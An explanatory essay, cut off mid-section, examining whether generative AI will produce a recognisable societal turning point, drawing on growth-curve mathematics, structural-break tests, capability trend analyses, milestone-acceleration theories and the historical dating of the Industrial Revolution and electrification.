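# Will there be a clear turning point at which generative AI visibly changes society?

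## What would count as a turning point

Generative artificial intelligence is software trained on very large collections of text, images, sound, video or computer code to produce new material of these kinds on request. The most familiar form is the chatbot, such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Newer systems also write whole programs, search the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

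Few people who follow generative AI doubt that it will change society to some degree, but they disagree about how. Some expect a moment, or a period of months, after which work, schooling or politics is plainly different, much as people speak of life before and after a war. Others expect a gradual change, like the spread of literacy, which had enormous effects but can't be dated to a particular year.

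This disagreement involves three separate questions: how large the change is, how abrupt it is, and whether people can recognise it while it happens. The size of a change does not determine how suddenly it happens, for example. The older debate about a "technological singularity", a point at which technical progress transforms the human condition, mixed up the same questions. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg collected nine meanings of the term, including accelerating growth, a shift to a new form of organisation and the point at which growth starts to slow. He also found confusion over whether the word referred to an event or a process.

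One of the models he describes separates how abruptly machines improve from how abruptly people notice. Suppose that machine ability rises at a constant rate, but people can barely distinguish between levels of ability far below their own. They will notice almost nothing for years, then see a startling jump as the machines cross the human range. The jump is in people's perception, so a graph of the machines' ability would not show it.

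In everyday use, a turning point is a datable moment or short period after which society is visibly different. Many people also call this an "inflection point," which causes confusion because the term has a different meaning in mathematics.

### Curves and their bends

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve starts bending the other way. An exponential curve, the path of anything that grows by the same percentage every year, has none because it always bends upwards. It has no other special point either. If a quantity follows A·e^(rt), its value s years later is always e^(rs) times as large, so the curve from 2030 onwards is the curve from 2020 onwards scaled up. The "knee" that people see in such a graph depends on where the graph ends. If a quantity doubles every year, a chart ending in 2020 looks flat until about 2016, while one ending in 2030 looks flat until about 2026.

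The share of people who use a technology cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot pass 100%. The usual model is the logistic curve, an S-shaped path with the formula

share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the rate of growth and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint the curve is almost exponential. At the midpoint the share has reached half the ceiling and gains the most per year, rK/4. After that each year adds less than the one before. So the inflection point of a logistic curve is where growth begins to slow, which is nearly the reverse of what a speaker usually means by announcing that AI has reached one.

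It is also hard to predict. The table shows two hypothetical technologies with the same growth rate of 0.6 a year. Adoption of the first reaches its midpoint at the start of 2027 and levels off at 80% of the population. Adoption of the second reaches its midpoint around the start of November 2025 and levels off at 40%. The last column shows plain exponential growth at the same rate.

| Start of year | Ceiling 80% | Ceiling 40% | Exponential |
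|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 6.7% | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| 2024 | 11.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| 2025 | 18.5% | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| 2026 | 28.3% | 20.9% | 41.8% |
| 2027 | 40.0% | 26.6% | 76.2% |

In 2022 and 2023 the two S-curves are about half a percentage point apart or less. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of more than a point at those levels, so its results could not distinguish a technology that will reach most of the population from one that will stall at two-fifths. The gap clearly exceeds the margin only in 2025. The early data therefore contain plenty of information about growth but very little about what will slow it. Real figures are harder to interpret, because the example takes the growth rate as known. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the rate, the ceiling and the midpoint together, and an error in one can hide an error in another.

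The review *Forecasting* (2020) cites the view that no estimate of a curve's ceiling can be trusted until the midpoint has passed. It adds that curve-fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low and too early, especially when the data are noisy, and advises analysts to choose the highest ceiling available. The uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive, as it did in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* put the peak of the second wave at 24 May. The curve fitted to data up to 25 May implied a final total of 223 cases. Four days later it implied 271, and by early June it had settled near 249. Even with daily counts, the method could identify the outbreak's turning points only five to ten days after each had occurred.

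There is a similar argument about AI. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled human would need, and has fitted an exponential curve to the results. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to the data instead. These curves place one inflection point just after September 2024 and a second in the near future, followed by a plateau. They fit the existing data more closely than METR's exponential, but they have more adjustable parameters, and the paper concedes that the comparison is not rigorous.

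Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, mocks this kind of forecast. His examples include United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates about to level off, energy forecasts that made the same mistake about solar power, and an S-curve that a team fitted to METR's data in early 2026, which the next model did not fit. He accepts that growth must slow eventually. He suggests expecting a process that nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that gives AI progress another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. Because the rule assumes no knowledge of the cause, it is weak evidence that the trend will hold, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that growth is already slowing.

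### Finding a break in a series

Testing for a structural break is a stricter way to identify a turning point than judging by eye. A structural break is a date at which the level or trend of a measured series changes by more than chance would explain. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) describes how to test for one. If the suspected date is known in advance, the analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the years before and after the date, and compares the errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst checks whether the improvement is larger than random noise would usually produce.

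The date is usually unknown, so the analyst repeats the comparison for every possible date and keeps the largest result. Because a search through hundreds of dates will turn up something impressive by luck alone, the threshold for significance has to be much higher. Even this higher threshold can mislead in small samples. In Hansen's example, which uses quarterly American output from 1960 to 2011, the standard calculation gave a probability of less than 1 in 100 that chance would produce so large a result. A simulation suited to the sample size gave about 1 in 10, so the finding was no longer significant.

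The estimated date of a break is uncertain. For a break in the volatility of the same output series, one method narrowed the date to a few months in 1983, while a more cautious method allowed any date from late 1980 to late 1993.

For a technology as young as generative AI, the breaks that matter are near the end of a series, where they are hardest to confirm. Few observations follow such a break, so a handful of good quarters may be a new trend or a lucky run. The standard rule therefore excludes the first and last 15% of the series from the search for breaks. In quarterly data from 1960 to late 2026, this excludes the last ten years, and with them the whole history of generative AI. A series that starts in 2016 loses only about eighteen months at the end, but it leaves a much shorter past for comparison.

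End-of-sample tests check whether the newest observations miss the old trend by unusually wide margins. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, tried them on output per worker. His simulations suggest that such a test would detect a lasting change of 0.7 percentage points in annual growth within five years only about half the time. A change of 1.4 points had slightly better than even odds of detection within two years. Data revisions can also overturn a finding. Strong evidence of a Canadian break in early 1999 disappeared entirely when statisticians revised the output figures in May 2002.

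### Four tests

A claimed turning point for generative AI has to answer to four tests, and passing one is no guarantee of passing the next.

1. There must be a break in some measured series, such as hours worked, exam results or the number of new firms. Without one, the claim rests on impressions.
2. People must be able to recognise the change at the time. American productivity growth in the 1990s is the cautionary case. Economists now date its acceleration to the middle of the decade, yet research that van Norden cites found that professional estimates of long-run growth barely moved until 1999 and then shot up in 2000. Even afterwards the date stayed loose: when Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, tested American manufacturing, some series broke around 1994 and others in 1997.
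3. The change must be attributable to generative AI. Late 2022 is an awkward starting line in this respect, because ChatGPT arrived while economies were still adjusting to the end of the pandemic and central banks were raising interest rates steeply. A series that bends in 2023 has several possible causes.
4. It must persist. A rush of curiosity that fades leaves society where it was, and so does a statistical break that the next revision removes.

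### Capability, adoption and effect

The first test also requires deciding what to measure. Capability is what the best systems can do when tested. Adoption is how many people and firms use them, how often and for what. Social effect is what changes as a result, in jobs, prices, classrooms or elections. Each can reach a turning point without the others. ChatGPT's release is a candidate mainly for adoption, since the family of models behind it had appeared months before the chat window that made it popular.

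The best-documented break so far is in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many standard tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, trying some 5,000 possible dates for the break between the lines. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with the record rising by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 afterwards. Two lines beat a single line in 80 to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters.

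That is good evidence of a speed-up, but the date is rather imprecise, since the 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. It is even less certain whether the change was abrupt. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes of curve on four measures of capability and found that three of the measures had accelerated. The best description was two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well.

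Recognition came late, because the analysis that dated the change to April 2024 needed data up to December 2025, twenty months later. On attribution, generative AI is clearly what improved, but Epoch AI could not isolate one cause within it. Within the same few months, developers had begun to use more computing power on each answer, to train more heavily by trial and error, and to have models write out their reasoning. The evidence is strongest on persistence. With data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI still found the top score among reasoning models rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year against 6 for other models. This newer analysis ties the change to the first reasoning models of September 2024, just outside the earlier analysis's interval for the date, but it sorts models into two groups and does not search for a date.

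None of this establishes that AI's effect on society changed sharply in 2024 or later. The acceleration showed up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train for them directly. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, although it had little data from before the reasoning models. The forum post *General capability* also points out that the size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions, much as with IQ, so ten points at one level may not be the same amount of ability as ten points at another. And before a higher score can change a workplace, someone has to buy the system, find a use for it and rearrange the work around it, and each step can take a different amount of time.

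## Are major technologies arriving at shorter intervals?

Generative AI has a record of only a few years, so some writers look for a turning point in a much longer history. They list past major changes, from the first living cells to the Internet, and observe that the gaps between them have shrunk from billions of years to decades. If the gaps keep shrinking, major changes will eventually come faster than people can absorb them, and the arrival of AI may be a sign that this time is close.

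### Kurzweil's milestones

The best-known version of the argument is *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argues that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces tools that speed up the next. He writes that a "paradigm shift" (a fundamental change of method) took a century or two by the year 1000 but only a few years by 2001, and that the rate of such shifts was doubling every decade.

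From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace, and that its first 25 years would produce a century's worth. The 25-year figure is exact if each decade runs at the pace reached at its end, because ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years of progress. If the pace rises smoothly instead, a century's worth takes about 30 years, and the whole century produces closer to 15,000 years' worth than 20,000.

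Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but claims that another technology then takes over and keeps the overall trend going. As evidence, he plots 49 calculators and computers, whose speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. These are measurements, but they cover only one technology, so he needs the milestone lists to show that change in general is accelerating.

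He charted several of them in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The horizontal axis of the main chart shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Agriculture, for example, appears at 11,000 years ago, about 6,100 years before the wheel and writing. The Industrial Revolution appears at 225 years ago, 125 years before radio, cars and modern physics. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the number of years by ten, so the distance from 10 to 100 years is the same as the distance from 1 billion to 10 billion. On these axes the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

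Kurzweil infers that by about 2045 change will be so fast that it ruptures human history, which he calls the Singularity. He grants that there would be no mathematical discontinuity, since growth rates would be enormous but finite. It would seem like a rupture to people whose own thinking had not sped up. His example is the Internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers over two years in the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and this time the public noticed. So even on Kurzweil's account, change seems sudden partly because of when people start paying attention.

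### A curve with an end date

Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but an exponential curve has no end date. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that the milestones follow a different curve, which does have one. He took the list behind one of Kurzweil's charts, 27 milestones that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled, and converted each gap into a rate. A gap of 100 years, for instance, becomes a rate of 0.01 milestones a year. The formula that fitted best was

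rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate of growth itself rises until the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Two hundred years before 2029 the formula gives about one milestone a century, 2,000 years before it about one a millennium, and 2 billion years before it about one every billion years. In 2029 the denominator is zero.

The curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates, which is less remarkable than it sounds because the gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion years. Over that range, a curve that missed every gap by a factor of 1.5 would still account for more than 99%.

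Korotayev found a second result more persuasive. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled his own list of 20 turning points without knowing of Modis's work, and the two men had no sources in common. Only one event, the origin of life, has much the same name and date in both lists. Yet Panov's list produced almost the same formula, with an end date of 2027. This also agreed with an older calculation from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, but the agreement convinced him that the acceleration was real.

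Korotayev still does not expect a singularity. World population left von Foerster's curve in the early 1970s, half a century before the supposed doomsday, and its growth has slowed since. Korotayev thinks technological change has begun to slow too. He interprets a date such as 2029 as roughly the point where a long acceleration turns into a long slowdown. This would be an inflection point in the mathematical sense, and nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil predicts.

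### Modis and the forecast for 2033

Modis also rejects the conclusion that Kurzweil drew from his data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) defines a milestone's importance as the amount of change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all his milestones are equally important, so one followed by half the usual gap must have introduced twice the usual change.

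Modis plotted this quantity against each milestone's number and fitted two curves. In the exponential one, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each gap is a little under half as long as the last. Plotted against calendar dates, these shrinking gaps produce Korotayev's hyperbola, so the two men are describing nearly the same pattern in different words. The other curve is bell-shaped, following the slope of a logistic curve. The change per milestone rises to a peak and then falls, and the gaps grow longer again. The two curves gave very different dates for the milestones expected after the Internet, which Modis places in 1995.

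| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |

The exponential version predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) found that no milestone had occurred on the first three dates. He counted this as a success for the logistic version, and suggested that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might occur in 2033.

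Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, dates it to 2023, and expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, repeats the forecast of a new cluster around 2050.

Modis acknowledges that AI's arrival in 2023 came ten years earlier than the forecast date of 2033. Measured from the Internet milestone in 1995, his logistic fit had predicted a gap of 38 years and his exponential fit a gap of 13 or 14, and the actual gap was 28. The exponential fit did worse, because it also required several other milestones by 2023. But the previous gap, between the Internet and the milestone before it (nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor), was 45 years, so on Modis's own dates the gaps were still shrinking, and by more than his logistic fit had predicted.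 One event cannot settle which fit is right. Modis had warned that the exponential fit's date for runaway change could easily be wrong by more than 20 years, and an error of that size is nearly as large as the difference between the two forecasts.

The new data point also moved the peak in the rate of change. The earlier fit put it in the mid-1990s, next to the Internet, which was then the last entry on the list. The 2025 fit puts it between the Internet and AI, again at the end of the list. This fit predicts a gap of 27 to 29 years after AI, about the same as the gap before it. The first clearly longer gap would begin only around 2050, so nobody will be able to check the predicted slowdown for decades.

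There is reason to be wary of Modis's S-curves, because fitted curves tend to level off too early. His 2012 chapter repeats forecasts from 2005 that Internet use would level off at 72% of the population in the United States and, outside America and the European Union, reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years. Use has since passed both levels by a wide margin, although he did allow for a second wave after a lull. The ceiling also depends heavily on the period chosen. His curve for world population since 1900 levels off this century at a little over 9 billion people, but when he fitted the same kind of curve to data since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1,750 billion.

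### What the lists measure

All these calculations depend on which events people chose. For the list that Kurzweil used, Modis collected 302 entries from 15 timelines, grouped them into clusters and used the average date of each cluster. He acknowledges that only 12 of the timelines were independent and that some of the material came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. He also says that he supplied the dates for one timeline and that another consisted of his own guesses. The shorter list in Modis's 2025 paper draws on the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a Nobel laureate's selection, one by Modis and a colleague, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. Averaging can also distort dates, as in the 2025 paper, which places the First World War in a cluster dated to 1896.

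Using many timelines reduces the influence of any one compiler's taste, but it doesn't remove biases that all the compilers share. The most likely shared bias comes from memory, since people know recent events in more detail than distant ones. Modis raised this objection to his own work in 2012, after someone told him he should have included Facebook. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. He conceded that if importance fades with distance in time, that alone could explain why milestones crowd together near the present. By 2025 he had included social media in his entry for AI, which read "Artificial intelligence, big data, social media".

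He replies that the very greatest events are remembered, and that his forecasts depend mainly on milestones since the Renaissance, which is too recent for anything so important to have been forgotten. This addresses forgetting but not the problem of how events are grouped. One of his entries combines the wheel, writing, the Giza pyramid and Hammurabi's laws, which span well over a thousand years, while the Internet and AI get separate entries despite being 28 years apart. A historian in the year 4000 might reasonably put the Internet and AI together under "computers", which would remove the latest gap.

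The logarithmic chart makes this bias hard to see. Suppose a compiler with no theory picks about three memorable events from each power of ten: three from between 10,000 and 100,000 years ago, three from between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on. The gaps will be tens of thousands of years in the first group and thousands in the second. Each gap is then a similar fraction of the event's age, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. The actual lists look much like this. The table counts the events in each list, using the midpoint where Panov gives a range and placing borderline dates in the older row.

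| Years before 2000 | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 4 | 2 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | 2 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 |

This weakens Korotayev's argument from independence. Two people who choose different events from different books will still get nearly the same curve if both spread their choices evenly over the powers of ten. This habit would also explain why the end dates tend to fall near the compiler's lifetime, since everyone counts backwards from the present. Korotayev lists several earlier attempts. The American historian Henry Adams, writing in 1909, arrived at 1921 by one calculation, though at 2025 by another. A Russian calculation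 of 2001 gave 1981, and Panov's method gave 2004. None of this proves that the acceleration is an illusion, because a real acceleration would produce the same even spread.

The charts also stop too early to test their own prediction. Each point shows the gap between one milestone and the next, so the latest milestone has no point yet, and the years without a milestone since then don't appear either. Continuing Korotayev's formula from the Internet in 1995 gives further milestones around 2012, 2020 and 2024. A supporter could count the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition by neural networks as the first of these, but the method has no rule for deciding whether it qualifies.

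### Was change faster before 1970?

Grouping matters most around 1900, where Modis has a single entry for electricity, radio, the telephone, the car, the aeroplane and modern physics. If each had its own entry, the gaps between entries would shrink to a few years and then lengthen again. That pattern would be close to the economist Robert Gordon's argument in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the great burst of change in the United States took place between 1870 and 1970.

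Gordon looks at how people lived. In 1870 most American households carried in water and fuel by hand and lit their rooms with lamps or candles. By 1940 a typical city home had electricity, running water, a flush toilet and central heating, and most of its equipment would be familiar today. Travel sped up from the horse to the jet airliner by the late 1950s and has hardly sped up since. Many of these changes could happen only once. After a city has clean piped water, no later invention can repeat the fall in deaths from waterborne disease.

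Gordon's statistical evidence is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. In the United States, total factor productivity grew after 1970 at about a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970. Its growth partly recovered from 1994 to 2004 as firms adopted computers and the Internet. This is better evidence than a list of milestones, because nobody has to decide which inventions were great. Korotayev cites Gordon's earlier work to support his own view that a slowdown has begun.

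Output statistics poorly capture the value of things people use for free, such as search engines and online maps. They also missed much of the value of earlier improvements, including longer lives, so the net effect on the comparison is uncertain. Gordon's account covers only one rich country. Hundreds of millions of people in China and India got electricity, telephones and motor vehicles after 1970, and for them the period of fastest change came later. Gordon makes a strong case against the claim that life everywhere changes faster with every decade, but his account is little help in predicting what AI will do, because faster change can follow a slow half-century.

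### Adoption lags and growth modes

"Shrinking intervals" can also refer to the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country, which economists call the adoption lag. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated these lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. The lag averaged 45 years but varied widely between countries, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

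This finding is much firmer than anything drawn from the milestone lists, but it concerns how quickly inventions spread, not how often they appear. Shorter lags can make change feel faster even when the pace of invention is steady. If a country receives an invention of 1900 after 60 years and an invention of 1960 after 10, the two arrive in 1960 and 1970, only 10 years apart, though they were invented 60 years apart. The quick uptake of generative AI fits the trend towards shorter lags, but it would fit whether AI proved as important as electricity or as minor as the fax machine. A technology's arrival in a country also doesn't show how much it is used there. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that while lags between rich and poor countries had narrowed, differences in how intensively they used new technologies had widened.

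The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a third kind of shrinking interval, the time the world economy takes to double. His *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides human history into three periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each new period was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Hanson reasoned that if another such change followed, the economy might double every couple of weeks. He took the amount the economy grew during each earlier period as weak evidence that this could happen within a century.

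Nobody could overlook a change on that scale, so Hanson's scheme offers the clearest turning point of all. It also rests on the fewest cases, since three modes give only two transitions. In Hanson's fit, the shift to industry was smoother than the shift to farming, because industry grew alongside farming and did not simply replace it.

The data are also weak. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that figures for population and output in the distant past are largely guesswork. He mainly criticizes the theory that growth accelerated continuously for thousands of years, and he thinks separate growth modes may describe history better. But his doubts about the early figures also apply to Hanson's estimates. If the Industrial Revolution is the only acceleration that the evidence clearly shows, there is no sequence to extrapolate,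 and a prediction of another jump has to rest on theories of growth.

### If the gaps really did halve

Suppose the acceleration is real, and each gap between great changes is half the one before. If the first change happens in year 0 and the second in year 1000, the next three happen in years 1500, 1750 and 1875. However many follow, they all happen within 2,000 years of the first, because 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … adds up to exactly 2,000. This example is close to Korotayev's formula, in which each gap is about 51% of the one before.

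Now suppose each change takes 50 years to spread through society, as people learn to use the technology and reorganise their work around it.

| Change | Begins | Years to the next | Earlier changes still under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1000 | 500 | 0 |
| 3 | 1500 | 250 | 0 |
| 4 | 1750 | 125 | 0 |
| 5 | 1875 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1937.5 | 31.3 | 0 |
| 7 | 1968.8 | 15.6 | 1 |
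| 8 | 1984.4 | 7.8 | 2 |
| 9 | 1992.2 | 3.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 1996.1 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 11 | 1998.0 | 1.0 | 4 |

Each of the first five changes ends before the next begins, so a historian could compare society before and after each one and attribute the difference to a single cause. The sixth is still under way when the seventh and eighth begin, and every later change also overlaps with others. When the eleventh begins, four others are still under way, so any figure for jobs or output reflects all five. Statistical tests would not help much in separating their effects, because the gaps are short. The ninth and tenth changes are only four years apart, which gives 16 quarterly figures, and even five years of data are often too few to confirm a break in productivity growth.

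The example also has no year before 2000 that stands out. Someone living in 1750 would look back on gaps of 1,000, 500 and 250 years and expect the next to be 125. Someone living in 1984 would see the same pattern on a smaller scale and have just as much reason to feel that history was speeding up in their own time. No real society could follow the pattern all the way to 2000, because the changes would have to come days and then seconds apart. Something would have to slow the process first, as happened with world population.

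Much depends on the assumption that each change takes 50 years to absorb. If that time halved whenever the gaps between changes did, the changes would stay separate. Comin and Hobijn found that part of this time has shortened, since technologies now reach countries sooner. But for the eleventh change to finish before the twelfth began, society would have to absorb it fully within a year, including retraining workers and rewriting laws. Those steps depend on people and institutions, which have not sped up nearly that much.

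Accelerating change is a poor argument for a clear turning point, although Kurzweil's readers often treat it as one, because a single technology stands out more when great changes are rare. If Gordon is right that the past half-century brought relatively few great changes, or Modis is right that nothing comparable will follow until about 2050, historians would find it easier to separate the effects of AI from those of other technologies of the same period.

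## How earlier technological turning points were dated

Economists can look for turning points in the British Industrial Revolution, the electrification of American factories and the spread of the computer because all three have long enough records. They usually measure productivity, either as output per hour of work or as total factor productivity. This leaves out much of what people mean by a changed society, but a lasting rise in productivity growth eventually changes how most people live.

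### The Industrial Revolution

Historians once described the Industrial Revolution as a "take-off" in the late eighteenth century, when the steam engine, the spinning jenny and the factory set off rapid growth. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts did much to overturn this view with a 1985 book. He showed that earlier writers had exaggerated the growth of industrial production, and therefore of the whole economy, according to *An inspiring and important economic historian*, a tribute from CAGE, a research centre at the University of Warwick. Knick Harley had also arrived at lower figures, and the two restated the case in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (Crafts and Harley, 1992).

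If Britain's economy grew more slowly during the Industrial Revolution than historians had thought, the country must have been richer at the start. Suppose income per person was 100 in 1850. If it had grown by 1% a year since 1760, it would have started at about 41. If it had grown by 0.5% a year, it would have started at about 64, and some of the growth historians credited to the famous inventions must have happened before them.

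Later evidence reversed part of the revision. Industry had employed more people in the mid-eighteenth century than Crafts had assumed, so fewer workers must have joined it afterwards, and more of its growth in output must have come from higher output per worker. Crafts raised his estimate of growth in output per worker, though not to the level that earlier writers had claimed, and he still held that the economy as a whole had changed gradually.

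Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, took the search back to 1250. They worked from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for such a long period. Their starting point is that the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and wages fall as the population grows. In its simplest form the relationship is

log(wage) = constant + log(productivity) − α × log(population)

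where α measures how strongly population pushes wages down. The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, gave them a way to estimate it. The plague killed so many people that they could treat the rise in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s as the result of a smaller workforce, which gave α a value of 0.70. At that value, a doubling of the population cuts wages by 38% if productivity stays the same. If the population doubles and wages hold steady, productivity must have risen by 62%.

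Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and wages rose a great deal. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity had apparently not grown in three centuries. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together. Under the formula, this is possible only if productivity was rising.

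Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of growth to 1600, but their evidence is less exact. In their simple model, 1600 is the most likely decade for the break, with a 60% probability that it came before 1640 and a 27% probability that it came after 1680. The model also includes a second break in 1810, but they chose that date in advance because of the Industrial Revolution, so it doesn't independently confirm that anything changed then.

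The size of the second break depends heavily on the model. In the simple version, productivity grew by 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810 and by 19% a decade afterwards. The fuller version accounts for steam power, which made land less important to production because coal replaced energy that had come from the land, such as fodder for horses. In that version, growth rises only from 2% a decade to 5%.

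The estimates also changed as the research progressed. The first version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth at 4% a decade up to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. In a March 2023 revision, Bouscasse and colleagues reported 3% a decade up to 1760 and 6% from 1770. They lowered these figures to 2% and 5% in the version published in 2025. The first break stayed at 1600 in all three versions, while the second became much smaller.

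Depending on the data series, sustained growth in England began in the Middle Ages, around 1600, in the 1660s or after 1800. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) finds no trend growth in output per person before the 1660s, then two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. Another reconstruction of output per person shows slow growth from as early as 1270. The economic historian Gregory Clark's productivity series is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

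People living at the time had little chance of noticing growth of 2% a decade, which adds up to about 8% over a forty-year working life. Most workers' pay didn't rise even that much, because rapid population growth held wages down. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity rose.

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the best economists of their age, firmly dismissed the possibility of lasting growth, as the historian E. A. Wrigley points out in a column for VoxEU. They had good reason, since food, fuel and most raw materials came from the land, and a growing population would have to farm increasingly poor soil. Their account fits the reconstructed figures for England between 1300 and 1630 very well. The three could see the cotton mills and steam engines of their own time, but had no precedent for sustained growth.

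French writers spoke of an industrial revolution in the first half of the nineteenth century, and Friedrich Engels used the term in 1845. It became common in English only after 1884, when the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published. By then the changes he described were about a century old. If the break of 1600 is the real beginning, economists took four hundred years to identify it, and it came well before the inventions that most people associate with the Industrial Revolution.

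### Electrification

Electricity has a much clearer starting date. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) begins with the incandescent lamp of 1879 and the first central power stations of 1881. Yet by the turn of the century, electricity lit only 3% of American homes and drove less than 5% of factory machinery, according to David's figures as reported in the newsletter Faster, Please! Electricity took about two more decades to drive half of factory machinery. Devine (1983) puts the share at about 78% in 1929, which was 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

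The break in productivity came late in this process. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The rise was more than a recovery from the First World War, because trend growth in output per hour also jumped, from 1.5% a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1% in the 1920s.

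The speedup was also unusually broad. Productivity growth rose in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already had an exceptional decade. David and Wright borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth like yeast, which raises the whole loaf, and growth like mushrooms, which spring up here and there for unrelated reasons. Harberger found the mushroom pattern in the 1970s and 1980s, but growth in the 1920s looked more like yeast, which points to a cause that many industries shared.

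David and Wright trace much of the delay to the way factories used power. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. At first, many owners added electric motors to this arrangement, with each motor turning one section of shafting to drive a group of machines. This system, called "group drive", saved some energy but left the factory's layout much as it was.

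The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories no longer needed such heavy walls and could spread out on a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through the building, and could alter one department without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and abandoning an old one that still worked made no financial sense.

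Two things changed in the years before the surge. From about 1914 to 1917, power from the large regional utilities became much cheaper in real terms, so fewer factories had reason to generate their own. Then the strong economy of the 1920s encouraged firms to build new plants, which they could design for electricity from the start.

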